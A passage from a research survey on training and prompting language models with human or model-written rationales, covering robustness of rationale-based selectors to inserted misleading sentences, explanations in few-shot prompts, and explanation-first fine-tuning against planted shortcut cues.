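Using the rationale as a target did not consistently protect the model. Selection clearly helped on FEVER. On MultiRC it reduced the fall in accuracy, but mainly because the model started with lower accuracy. On SQuAD the final score was slightly lower than ordinary BERT's.

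Two sentiment datasets without human rationales gave opposite results. On beer reviews, the misleading sentence cut accuracy from 93.8% to 59.5% for ordinary BERT but only to 88.0% with selection. On hotel reviews, ordinary BERT fell from 99.5% to 79.3%, and the model with selection fell from 94.0% to 59.3%. Selection can protect the classifier only from text that the selector rejects. The hotel task was to judge cleanliness, and when Chen and colleagues inserted a sentence about a dirty or clean car, the selector picked out the adjective 98.5% of the time.

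Training on human rationales made the selector better at finding evidence but worse at rejecting sentences inserted to mislead it. On MultiRC, the F1 score for selecting the right sentences rose from 15.8 to 36.1, but the share of inserted sentences that the selector let through also rose, from 35.8% to 58.7%. The inserted sentences reuse words from the question, so they probably look much like the evidence that annotators mark. Models trained on rationales lost more accuracy under attack, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, but these models also started higher, and accuracy under attack was almost the same either way (63.7% and 63.6%).

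Training the selector to reject irrelevant sentences worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalised the selector for selecting them. For the FEVER model trained on rationales, accuracy under attack rose from 81.4% to 86.1%, and the share of texts in which the selector selected the evidence and avoided the attack rose from 11% to 64%. The inserted sentences were unrelated to the texts, so this training required no advance knowledge of the attack.

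Marked text can also serve as additional training examples for an ordinary classifier. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) tried this with models that use clinical reports to identify where a cancer began. The models learned to highlight similar words when trained on rationales together with full reports, but not when trained on rationales alone.

### Explanations in prompts

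A large language model can use explanations as input without further training. A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples, and each can include an explanation of its answer.

Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, made such explanations from attributions. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller model than GPT-3.5, on each task and used input times gradient to find the five most important words in each example. They then stated in the prompt that these words were important clues to the correct answer. Across seven tasks, GPT-3.5 averaged 72.7% with these keywords, 60.8% with answers alone and 62.9% with step-by-step explanations written by people.

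Most of this gain depended on the choice of examples. Krishna and colleagues used examples that GPT-3.5 had got wrong and that GPT-2 got wrong with the most confidence. When they chose examples at random and kept the keywords, the average was 62.0%, 1.2 points above the prompts with answers alone. *Self-AMPLIFY* (2024) has the language model generate its own explanations, so it doesn't need a second model. It reports gains for models with 7 billion parameters but doesn't assess the quality of the explanations.

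*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) found that human explanations added almost nothing to accuracy. It tested four models from 2024, whose publicly known sizes range from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with six examples in each prompt. Average accuracy on e-SNLI was 72.4% without explanations and 72.6% with human ones. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, it fell from 79.1% to 77.3%.

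Explanations written by another language model often did better. Explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini raised accuracy from 58.7% to 81.4% at detecting sarcasm and from 67.1% to 91.6% at evaluating logical expressions. But asking the models to reason step by step, without any examples, had already given 75.2% and 80.6%. Much of the gain may therefore come from getting a model to write out its reasoning rather than from the content of the example explanations.

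The content of the explanations did matter on e-SNLI. Dhaini and colleagues swapped human explanations between examples in a selected set, and accuracy fell by 10.6 points from 76.2%, to below the level without explanations. The same swap on ECQA changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. As in the random-token controls, natural language inference depended more on the right explanation than some other tasks did.

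### Fine-tuning a model to explain before it answers

In fine-tuning, an explanation can be both a training target and a model input. The model is trained to generate the explanation, and if it does so before answering, the explanation becomes part of the input for the answer.

*Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) tested this with planted shortcuts. The study selected 1,000 training examples so that a cue, such as text length or the tense of the first verb, predicted the label perfectly. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 either to answer directly or to write an explanation first, and tested the resulting models on data without that planted correlation. The table shows results for e-SNLI, reduced to two labels, and for CREAK, which contains true and false claims. The last two rows are averages over four cues.

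| Measure | e-SNLI, answer only | e-SNLI, explanation first | CREAK, answer only | CREAK, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no planted cue | 91.6% | 89.2% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy, planted cue | 71.4% | 84.4% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Correlation of answers with the cue | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.23 |

The correlation measures how closely the answers follow the cue when the cue no longer predicts the label, so its fall is good evidence that GPT-3 relied on the cue less. On two other datasets, accuracy changed by −0.2 and +2.5 points.

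Ludan and colleagues also ran a version of the random-token control by giving each training example an explanation from another example with the same label. Averaged over both datasets and three of the cues, real explanations raised accuracy by 10.25 points and the swapped ones by 2.85. Most of the benefit therefore came from the content of the explanations. Explanations that GPT-3 itself wrote after being shown the correct labels also helped, with gains of 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human ones.

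Explaining first lowered performance when there was no shortcut to correct. Without a planted cue, the smallest GPT-3 model lost an average of 13.2 points, possibly because it wrote poor explanations. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that training on rationales sometimes lowers a model's performance and sometimes makes it more reliable, depending on the task's difficulty.

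Even this method doesn't force the answer to depend on the explanation, because the model still has the original text when it answers. A more direct test would change the explanation before the model answers and check whether the answer changes. Dhaini and colleagues used such a test to score explanations that models wrote for their own answers. They also used a second measure of faithfulness, which combines three other checks, and the two measures disagreed on about half of the explanations.
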